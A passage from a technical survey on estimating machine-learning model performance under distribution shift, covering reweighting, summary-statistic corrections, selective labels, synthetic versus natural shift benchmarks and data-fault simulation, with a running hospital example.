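These tests favour any weighting method, because adding a tenth of the second part to the source ensures some overlap. Census records from different American states and years are a harder test. For shifts that raised the loss by 0.24 to 0.34, EPA was off by 0.055 on average and the other methods by at least 0.163. EPA also recognised 97.8% of the census shifts as harmful, but all of them were harmful, so false alarms were impossible and a method that always raised the alarm would have scored 100%.

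EPA fails when the relationship between the inputs and the label changes in a way that the matched statistics don't reveal. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that if no model could do well on both source and target, λ is large and no weighting method is reliable. The available data cannot rule this out, because calculating λ requires target labels. The data do show when step 2 cannot match the target's statistics, which is a reason to distrust the estimate.

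### When the target provides only summaries

Hospitals and companies often cannot share individual records but publish averages. *Risk Projection for Time-to-event Outcome Leveraging Summary Statistics With Source Individual-level Data* (2020) recalibrates a disease-risk model for a new population using that population's disease incidence and summaries of its risk factors. It reweights the source patients to resemble the new population, whereas existing methods matched only the incidence.

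Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, ask how far to trust such figures. They have individual records from a source, but only subgroup counts and averages from the target. The averages can include the outcome, so someone at the target has already collected labels. Their method, SAGE, improves a model instead of estimating its error rate. It starts with the coefficients that fit the source best and uses the source records to learn how each summary relates to the direction the coefficients would have to move to reduce the loss. It then calculates a full correction from the differences between the source and target summaries, and applies a fraction γ of it.

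To choose γ, Zhang and Rothenhäusler use a random shift model. It divides all possible records into many small regions and makes each one more or less common at random. The inputs and their relation to the label can both change, but in no particular direction. The fraction is then

γ = (1/n_s + δ²) / (1/n_s + δ² + 1/n_t)

where n_s is the number of source records, n_t the number of target records behind the summaries, and δ² the strength of the shift. To estimate δ², they standardise each difference between the summaries by the amount that sampling alone would produce. Without a shift, the squares of these numbers average about 1, and any excess measures the shift.

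With 5,000 source records and 300 target records, γ is 0.06 if there is no shift, so the source model hardly changes. If the squares average 3, δ² is 0.0071 and γ rises to 0.69. Under this model, reweighting the source to match all the summaries exactly, with the same kind of weights as EPA's, is equivalent to setting γ = 1 in large samples. Doing so ignores the summaries' sampling error, which is unwise when they describe only a few people.

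They tried this on predictions of blood lead levels from American health surveys at least 10 years apart. The table gives the average squared error with summaries covering 800 people and with summaries covering 10.

| Method | 800 people | 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| Source model, unchanged | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| SAGE | 0.074 | 0.085 |
| Full correction (γ = 1) | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| Fraction chosen as if there were no shift | 0.083 | 0.106 |
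| Reweighting to match the summaries | 0.087 | 0.095 |

Even averages over 10 people were useful, though the full correction made some individual predictions worse than no correction. In another test, a neural network trained on Californian hospital payments improved in six of seven Midwestern states, with squared error falling by 26% to 39% in three of them.

SAGE's choice of γ depends on the shift having no particular direction, but a policy of testing fewer sick patients would shift the data in a particular direction. The summaries can partly reveal such a shift. If the random shift model holds, the standardised differences follow a bell curve that is wider than usual, and a plot of them against a standard bell curve is a straight line. For some of the widest gaps between lead surveys, the plot was S-shaped, which suggests that something more systematic had also happened. SAGE still improved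 those predictions, so a plot that isn't straight doesn't mean that the correction will fail. However, the check covers only the quantities in the summaries, and three or four figures are too few to judge the shape of the plot.

### When the source labels are incomplete

All these estimates borrow error rates from labelled source records, and those records may be a biased selection. A lender learns who repays only among the people it lent to, and a hospital may confirm a diagnosis only in patients whose doctors ordered a test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate a model's target loss when the source has this problem and the inputs have shifted as well. The target loss is

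average over source records of [ q(x)/p(x) · D/π(x) · loss ]

where D is 1 if the record has a label and 0 if not, and π(x) is the probability that a source record with inputs x has one. Suppose that patients over 70 are twice as common in the target, and that the source has labels for a quarter of them. Each labelled patient over 70 then counts 2 × 4 = 8 times.

Weights multiplied in this way can become very uneven, so Ulichney and Coston add a correction similar to the one in Subbaswamy and colleagues' worst-case search. They fit a model on separate data to predict the loss from the inputs and average its predictions over the unlabelled target records. They then add the weighted average difference between actual and predicted losses on the labelled source records.

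They tested the method on American intensive-care records, using a model trained at one hospital and three target hospitals with different patients. When they simulated the outcomes, so that the true loss was known, their estimate had the least bias at all three target hospitals. Estimates that corrected only for the change in patients, or only for the missing labels, could be badly biased, although each had a typical error similar to the new method's at one of the hospitals. With real laboratory results, the methods often disagreed, for example about how well the model would predict low blood oxygen. Nobody knows which method was right in those cases, because untested patients have no recorded outcome.

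The method rests on four assumptions:

| Assumption | Would the data show a violation? |
|---|---|
| Among patients with the same recorded inputs, having a label is unrelated to the outcome | No |
| The relation of outcome to inputs is the same at both hospitals | No |
| Every kind of source patient has some chance of having a label | Partly |
| No kind of patient is vastly more common in the target | Partly, from the inputs |

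In simulations that violated one assumption at a time, the estimate held up well when labels became rare for some patients or when the two populations became less alike. It became increasingly biased when labels depended on something unrecorded or when the relationship between inputs and outcome changed. The method is therefore most vulnerable to violations that give the evaluator no warning. The assumption about labels fails, for example, if a doctor orders a test because a patient looks ill but doesn't record that reason.

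The assumption that everyone has some chance of a label can also fail completely. If the first hospital diagnosed only the patients it tested, and the model used test status as an input, the records would contain no labelled untested patients, so there would be no way to estimate the 60% error rate from them.

### What a few labels add

Labels from the target remove the need for most of these assumptions. If doctors diagnose 100 random patients at the second hospital, the model's error rate on them estimates the 11.2% directly, with a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. Unlabelled records can make this estimate more precise. The evaluator estimates the error rate from the model's confidence on all the records, then adds the average difference between actual and predicted errors on the 100 labelled patients. This works even if the confidence estimate is wrong, because the labelled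 patients correct it on average. Here the standard error falls only to about 2.8 points, because the model's confidence predicts its errors poorly.

*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach to labels that are not a random sample. In its example, people in high-income areas are more likely to have labels because they find it easier to attend medical appointments. The evaluator has to estimate each person's chance of having a label, which again requires assuming that nothing unrecorded affects that chance.

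Guaranteeing coverage for every class takes more labels. Han and colleagues calculate the minimum number of labels each class needs before a prediction set can have a finite cut-off with 90% coverage, at 95% confidence for all classes together. The minimum is 74 labels per class when there are 60 classes and 42 when there are two. If 10% of patients are sick, finding 42 sick ones takes about 420 diagnoses on average. With 74 labels per class, the guaranteed sets in their experiment were 4.4 times as large as sets based on the same labels without the guarantee, and with 149 they were still 2.3 times as large. Halving the acceptable error in a cut-off takes about four times as many labels.

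Labels also help far more than reweighting when repairing a model. Amoukou and colleagues adapted their models using either labelled target records or source records reweighted with EPA. When both inputs and labels had shifted, the labelled target records improved performance by 37% to 50%, compared with 6% to 18% for the reweighted source records.

An evaluator who can label only a few cases can choose ones that help estimate what the other evidence leaves unknown. In the hospital example, that is s, the number of sick patients among the tested. Diagnosing 50 random tested patients would estimate s with a standard error of 12, and so the overall error rate with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. This is four times as precise as diagnosing 100 patients from the whole hospital. But the estimate of the overall error rate is valid only if 10% of patients are sick and the four error rates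 still hold. The 50 diagnoses also provide no information about the model's errors on untested patients.

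## When should a test specify the shift, and when should it infer it?

An evaluator who wants to know a model's loss on a target distribution q seldom has enough labelled records from q, and so scores the model on a substitute. For a specified shift, the substitute is a stress-test distribution s that the evaluator has built. For an inferred shift, it is a reconstruction r, which combines partial evidence about q with an assumption about the rest. Apart from sampling error, the two estimates are wrong by

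specified: |L(s) − L(q)|

inferred: |L(r) − L(q)|

The evaluator knows s completely, but the change it describes may never happen. If it doesn't, L(s) can be far from L(q), even when L(s) is measured perfectly. The change behind r has already happened, but r is certain to match q only if the assumption is true.

| | Specified shift | Inferred shift |
|---|---|---|
| What must the evaluator know? | The change itself, and whether it affects the labels | Some facts about the target, and an assumption that links it to the source |
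| Are labels available? | Yes, from the source records | Usually only for the source |
| Can the test isolate a cause? | Yes, by changing one thing at a time | Only with extra evidence, such as logs from the data pipeline |
| Is the shift known to occur? | No, unless someone has planned it | Yes, though its nature may be unclear |
| Can the test run before deployment? | Yes | Only if the target already exists and has released some data |

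For example, the first hospital's evaluator can simulate a complete failure of the laboratory's data feed by deleting every test result. If the model then treats these patients like other untested patients with the same disease status, it errs on 60 of the 100 sick patients and 45 of the 900 healthy ones, or 10.5% overall. This figure is correct for the simulated failure, though such a failure may never occur. Testing did fall at the second hospital, but weighting by test status gave an estimated error rate of 8.8% there, when the true rate was 11.2%.

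Before deployment there is often nothing to infer from, so it matters how well constructed shifts predict real ones.

### Synthetic and natural shifts in photographs

In the largest early comparison, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) scored 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Their synthetic shifts altered existing photographs with noise, blur, simulated fog or adversarial changes (small alterations computed to cause errors). Their natural shifts used unaltered images from other sources, such as ImageNetV2, a reproduction of the original ImageNet test set.

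More accurate models tend to do better on shifted data too, so Taori and colleagues separated robustness from general accuracy. They fitted a curve β that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the shifted set from its accuracy on the ordinary one. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary set and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted one. If standard models with 80% ordinary accuracy usually get 70% on the shifted set, a model that goes from 80% to 75% has an effective robustness of 5 points.

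Robustness to synthetic shifts hardly predicted robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for robustness averaged over image corruptions and −0.05 for robustness to adversarial changes. But for the standard models, accuracy on the ordinary held-out test predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 after rounding). The held-out test therefore ranked those models correctly, although it overstated how accurate each would be on ImageNetV2.

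The correlations are low partly because nearly all the models were about equally robust, which left little for a test to predict. Even one of the best models, trained on 300 million extra images, dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. Robustness varied far more on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions that Hendrycks and colleagues introduced at about the same time. Taori and colleagues found that a model trained on synthetic alterations of images had an effective robustness of 11.2 points there, and one trained against adversarial changes had 22.7. How well a test predicts robustness therefore depends on the natural shift.

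The usefulness of a constructed test also depends on whether it resembles the shift. Brightness changes and some kinds of blur correlated better with natural shifts between datasets than other corruptions did. Resistance to adversarial changes correlated best with stability between neighbouring video frames, which also differ only slightly. But on one set of video frames, adversarial training made models of a common design 8.5 points less accurate on average in the worst frames, even though their effective robustness was high. An average over dozens of corruptions poorly predicts how well a model will handle new photographs, but a fog test may still predict how well it will handle fog.

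Methods for inferring accuracy without labels have a related problem, because researchers have mostly tested them on constructed shifts. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares 10 such methods on 29 shifted datasets and provides 1,444 trained models. The methods work on synthetic corruptions but perform poorly on the more varied natural shifts. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) uses a sensible design for such comparisons, sorting the shifts into two synthetic groups and one natural group so that the validation shifts differ in both style and strength from any that a method has already been exposed to.

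### Do real shifts change the inputs or their meaning?

In a table, the same recorded inputs can go with different outcomes in different places, because the table leaves out much that affects the outcome. This is less of a problem with images, since a photograph of a dog usually shows a dog wherever it was taken. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes accounts for a drop in accuracy. It used data on the American census, traffic accidents and taxi journeys, mostly comparing one state or city with another.

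To divide a drop into parts, they used an earlier method that compares both places on a shared distribution of inputs, with density

s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The shared input distribution gives most weight to inputs that are common in both the source and the target. The change in the model's performance from the source inputs to the shared inputs, keeping the source's labels, measures part of the covariate shift. The change from the source's labels to the target's labels on the shared inputs measures concept shift. The change from the shared inputs to the target's inputs, keeping the target's labels, measures the rest of the covariate shift.

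If test status is the only input for the two hospitals, 23.9% of patients in the shared distribution are tested. The error rate is 9.2% at the first hospital and 9.0% on the shared inputs with that hospital's labels. It rises to 11.4% on the shared inputs with the second hospital's labels, then falls to 11.2% on the second hospital's own data. Concept shift therefore adds 2.4 percentage points, and covariate shift removes 0.4.

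Liu and colleagues found 169 source–target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Concept shift caused over half of the drop in 87.2% of them, although their introduction gives the share as 80%. They also trained 22 kinds of model with 200 settings each, and checked how well source accuracy predicted target accuracy:

| Source and target | Accuracy drop (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² between source and target accuracy |
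|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi journeys, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

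Source accuracy predicted target accuracy well only in the last two rows, where covariate shift dominated. In the other five, a held-out test was a weak guide even for choosing a model. R² doesn't closely follow the size of the concept shift, since Bogotá has the largest concept-shift share but Oregon has the lowest R².

This is a serious limitation for tests that change only the inputs. Reweighting patients by age, or generating older patients with labels from the source's pattern, leaves p(y | x) unchanged and so omits the kind of shift that caused most of the performance loss in these data. Editing a recorded value and keeping the label does change the relation between label and record, but it imitates a recording error rather than a place where people with the same age, job and education earn less.

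Liu and colleagues attribute much of the concept shift to missing variables. This suggests that an evaluator can construct concept shift by reweighting real records on a column that the model doesn't use, such as the patient's ward or postcode. If outcomes vary with that column among patients with the same inputs, reweighting changes the relation between inputs and label without editing any record.

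The 169 pairs come from only a few datasets, and they show what causes large drops, which may differ from what causes small ones. The shift in the public insurance data between 2010 and 2017 was mostly covariate, so a model used in one place over time may face less concept shift than one moved to a new place, but a single pair of years is weak evidence. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in August 2025) expanded the same researchers' study to 8 datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Concept shift was again the most common kind. Methods that train for the worst case over a set of distributions did no better than ordinary ones, and performance depended more on the kind of model and its settings than on the choice of set.

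### Tabular foundation models under natural shifts

In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (July 2026), Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues tested nine models, including several versions of TabPFN, on three datasets. The datasets came from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), a collection of tables with natural splits. The tasks were to predict voting in the American South from records of other regions, high blood lead in children across levels of household poverty, and repayment of home loans where the share of repayers had changed.

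The drop in AUC ranged from 0.003 for voting to 0.060 for blood lead, and models that did better on ordinary test data tended to do better on shifted data. Mitra's AUC fell the most on the loan data, although it had been by far the most stable of three models in Biloš and colleagues' constructed test, which replaced values with their ranks. Choosing a model because it withstands a change of scale could therefore mean choosing the one least suited to a change in borrowers.

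The loan results are uncertain because the ordinary test set has only 278 records. With that many records, an AUC near 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.03, even if half the borrowers repaid. All the models share those records, so if the sample happened to be easy to predict, every model would appear to degrade. Loza and colleagues call the loan data a label shift and at one point name label shift as the most important kind for these models, although their largest drop was for blood lead. A pure label shift cannot lower the true AUC of a fixed model, because AUC does not depend on how common each label is. If the loss on the loans is more than chance, the mix of borrowers who repaid, or of those who did not, must have changed as well.

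### Learning from simulated errors

Some methods use specified shifts to interpret unlabelled data from the live system. Schelter and colleagues proposed one in *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data* (2020). The user lists typical data errors, and a second model learns how the first model's outputs look when those errors lower its performance. The documentation of BBVA's *PerformancePredictor*, an open-source version from the Spanish bank, sets out the steps:

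1. Take labelled records that the model did not train on and apply one of the listed errors to them.
2. Run the model. Note its true performance and the percentiles of its outputs, by default every fifth percentile from 0 to 100.
3. Repeat for the other errors. Each gives one training example, with the percentiles as inputs and the performance as the answer.
4. Fit a regression model to these examples. In live use, give it the percentiles of the outputs on unlabelled records, and it returns an estimated performance.

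The evaluator needs no formula for the shift and no access to the model's internals. The 2020 paper reports reliable predictions in most cases, and better results than several baselines even when the data contained errors the user had not listed. However, beating a baseline on unlisted errors is a weaker result than estimating performance accurately. BBVA warns that the method can miss drops in performance, and says it requires that the inputs have shifted and that the user knows in advance what kind of shift to expect. In the bank's own experiments, the method sometimes worked under label shift too.

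The hospital example shows how an unlisted change can defeat the method. Suppose the evaluator simulates only failures of the laboratory feed, deleting between none and all of the test results at random. As the deleted share k rises from 0 to 1, the error rate rises from 9.2% to 10.5% and the share of patients with an alarm falls from 15.2% to 8.5%:

error rate = 9.2% + 1.3% · k

alarm rate = 15.2% − 6.7% · k

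At the second hospital, the alarm rate is 13.2%. In the simulations, that rate corresponds to k = 0.30 and an error rate of 9.6%, so the second model would estimate about 9.6% instead of the true 11.2%. Adding simulated falls in the number of sick patients would make the estimate worse, because in those simulations an alarm rate of 13.2% corresponds to an error rate of 8.9%. The model's answers would look the same in all three situations, and nothing in the training examples would indicate that the error rate is 11.2%.

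The choice of regression model can also limit the predictions. BBVA's default, a random forest, averages error rates from its training examples, so it can never predict one above the highest simulated, which is 10.5% here. An evaluator should therefore simulate data errors more severe than any expected, and test the predictor on types of data error left out of its training entirely.

BBVA's software can also detect how unlabelled live data differ from the old records and simulate corruptions to match, so the simulations reflect a shift that has actually happened. Van Breugel and colleagues' generated test sets use target information similarly, and their estimates for British cancer patients improved when more of the British features were supplied. But a fall in recorded test results may mean that doctors are ordering fewer tests or that software is losing the results, and neither method can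 distinguish between these causes from the values alone.

### Population changes mixed with data faults

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest and colleagues address this ambiguity by distinguishing the true inputs X from the recorded inputs X*. A population change alters P(X, Y), while a data fault alters P(X* | X), the way the pipeline turns true values into recorded ones.

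The first experiment shows what happens when an evaluator assumes the wrong shift. A model predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will leave. In the first scenario, customers listen less. In the second, a failed lookup sets the listening figures to zero in half of the records. In the third, both happen. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

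| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Listening figures lost | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When a customer's listening is wrongly recorded as zero, importance weighting treats the customer as having stopped listening, so it overestimates how many customers will leave. Optimal transport here matches each new record to an old one and gives it that record's label. This works when only the recording has changed, but fails when customers really listen less, because they are then more likely to leave. When both changes occurred, assuming that nothing had changed gave the best estimate, presumably because the two effects partly cancelled.

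Leest and colleagues' procedure is:

1. Take a batch of older records with known labels and a batch of new records without labels.
2. Compare the pipeline's logs for the two batches and flag each operation that has changed.
3. Reproduce each flagged fault on the older records, and fill any resulting gaps as the live system does.
4. Choose variables A that the faults have not affected, and weight each older record by P_new(A) / P_old(A). If a fault strikes at random, A can include the damaged columns, using only the new records that escaped the fault.
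5. Run the model on the altered records and score it against the old labels, using the weights. The result estimates current performance.
6. Undo one fault, leave the other faults and the weights in place, and score the model again. The difference estimates the gain from repairing that fault.

Step 3 depends on what the team has logged:

| Fault | What to log | How to reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
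| Missing field | Whether the field was blank before the software filled it | Blank it at the new rate |
| Failed lookup in another table | Whether the lookup succeeded | Blank all the columns from that table together |
| Outdated summary figures | The age of the figures | Substitute older figures |
| Delayed events | The length of the delay | Drop the latest events and recalculate |
| Changed conversion | The original values beside the converted ones | Draw new values from the conversion seen in the new data |
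| Software update in stages | Which version handled each record | Assign versions in the new proportions and recalculate |

Step 4 assumes that the distribution of inputs and labels for each value of A has not changed, so the procedure cannot reproduce concept shift that A does not capture.

Leest and colleagues tested it on the twelve public TableShift datasets and on customer departures, taxi journeys and loan defaults over time. The population changes were natural and the faults simulated. With missing values as the fault, the average errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, were:

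| What the estimate reproduces | TableShift | Customer departures | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
| Population change, by weighting on all inputs | 2.55 | 4.87 | 1.80 |
| Data fault, by optimal transport | 5.79 | 6.27 | 1.61 |
| Population change, by weighting on unaffected data | 2.54 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| Logged fault | 2.69 | 12.32 | 5.60 |
| Population change and logged fault | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

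Reproducing both gave the smallest error in most comparisons. One exception was the F1 score on loan defaults with missing values, where assuming no change gave a smaller error (2.90 against 3.39). Weighting for the population also lowered the average error in the estimated gain from repair for every combination of dataset, fault and measure. For example, with missing values in the customer data, that error fell from 1.55 points of accuracy to 0.87.

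These conditions favour the procedure, because Leest and colleagues gave it a list of the faults present and spread the missing values at random, as step 3 does when it reproduces them. A real lookup might fail mainly for new customers, who may also be more likely to leave. In a further test, they introduced four faults at once and left some of them off the list. The procedure's errors grew as they left off more, but reproducing even one fault gave better estimates of current performance than importance weighting did.

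Another test followed the customer model through twelve simulated weeks with up to five faults, where labels arrived after 37 days. In week 6, the customer profile lookup failed for many records, but repairing it would have gained little. Correcting the payment categories would have gained the most. In week 9, correcting the currency units was the most valuable repair, but its estimated gain was slightly negative without the population weights. The procedure missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled. The simulated faults did not cause that fall, and the weights could not reproduce it from the available inputs.

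### One hospital before launch and six months later

Suppose the first hospital is about to launch its model. It has 1,000 labelled records and no live data, so the evaluator has to specify the shifts. The planned replacement of the laboratory analyser comes first, because it is certain to happen. The evaluator can test it directly by multiplying the old results by 1.1 and running the model again. Deleting all the results simulates a complete failure of the feed, and gives an error rate of 10.5% overall and 60% among the sick. Doctors may also change whom they test in a way that nobody can predict, so the evaluator should search for the worst case among the testing policies that the doctors consider possible.

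Before launch, the evaluator should also make sure that the system logs each test order separately from its result. Otherwise, nobody could later tell whether a missing result was lost or the test was never ordered.

Six months on, results appear in only 16.5% of records, down from 26%. Most diagnoses are still unconfirmed. The log shows that doctors ordered the test for 22% of patients and that the feed lost a quarter of the results at random. The evaluator could now estimate the error rate in several ways:

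| Assumption | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 9.2% |
| Doctors test fewer patients, and no results are lost | 8.2% |
| The feed loses results, and testing is unchanged | 9.7% |
| Both, with weights based on test orders | 9.1% |

The log supports the last of these, which follows Leest and colleagues' procedure but still assumes that 31% of patients with an order are sick, as before launch. The evaluator can check this assumption by having doctors confirm the diagnosis of 100 random patients with an order. If only 18 are sick, that is more than three standard errors below 31%, so doctors have changed whom they test as well as how many. Assuming that 10% of all patients are sick, as before, the corrected estimate is 11.0% overall and 45% among the sick.

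Checking the error rate directly would take more labels, because 100 random patients from the whole hospital are too few to distinguish 11.0% from 9.1%.

The hospital must also decide whether to repair the feed. On the corrected figures, a repair would increase the overall error rate from 11.0% to 11.2%, because the model raises more false alarms for healthy patients when it has their results. But for every 1,000 patients, the model would also find 5 more of the sick while raising about 7 more false alarms, a trade-off most doctors would probably accept.
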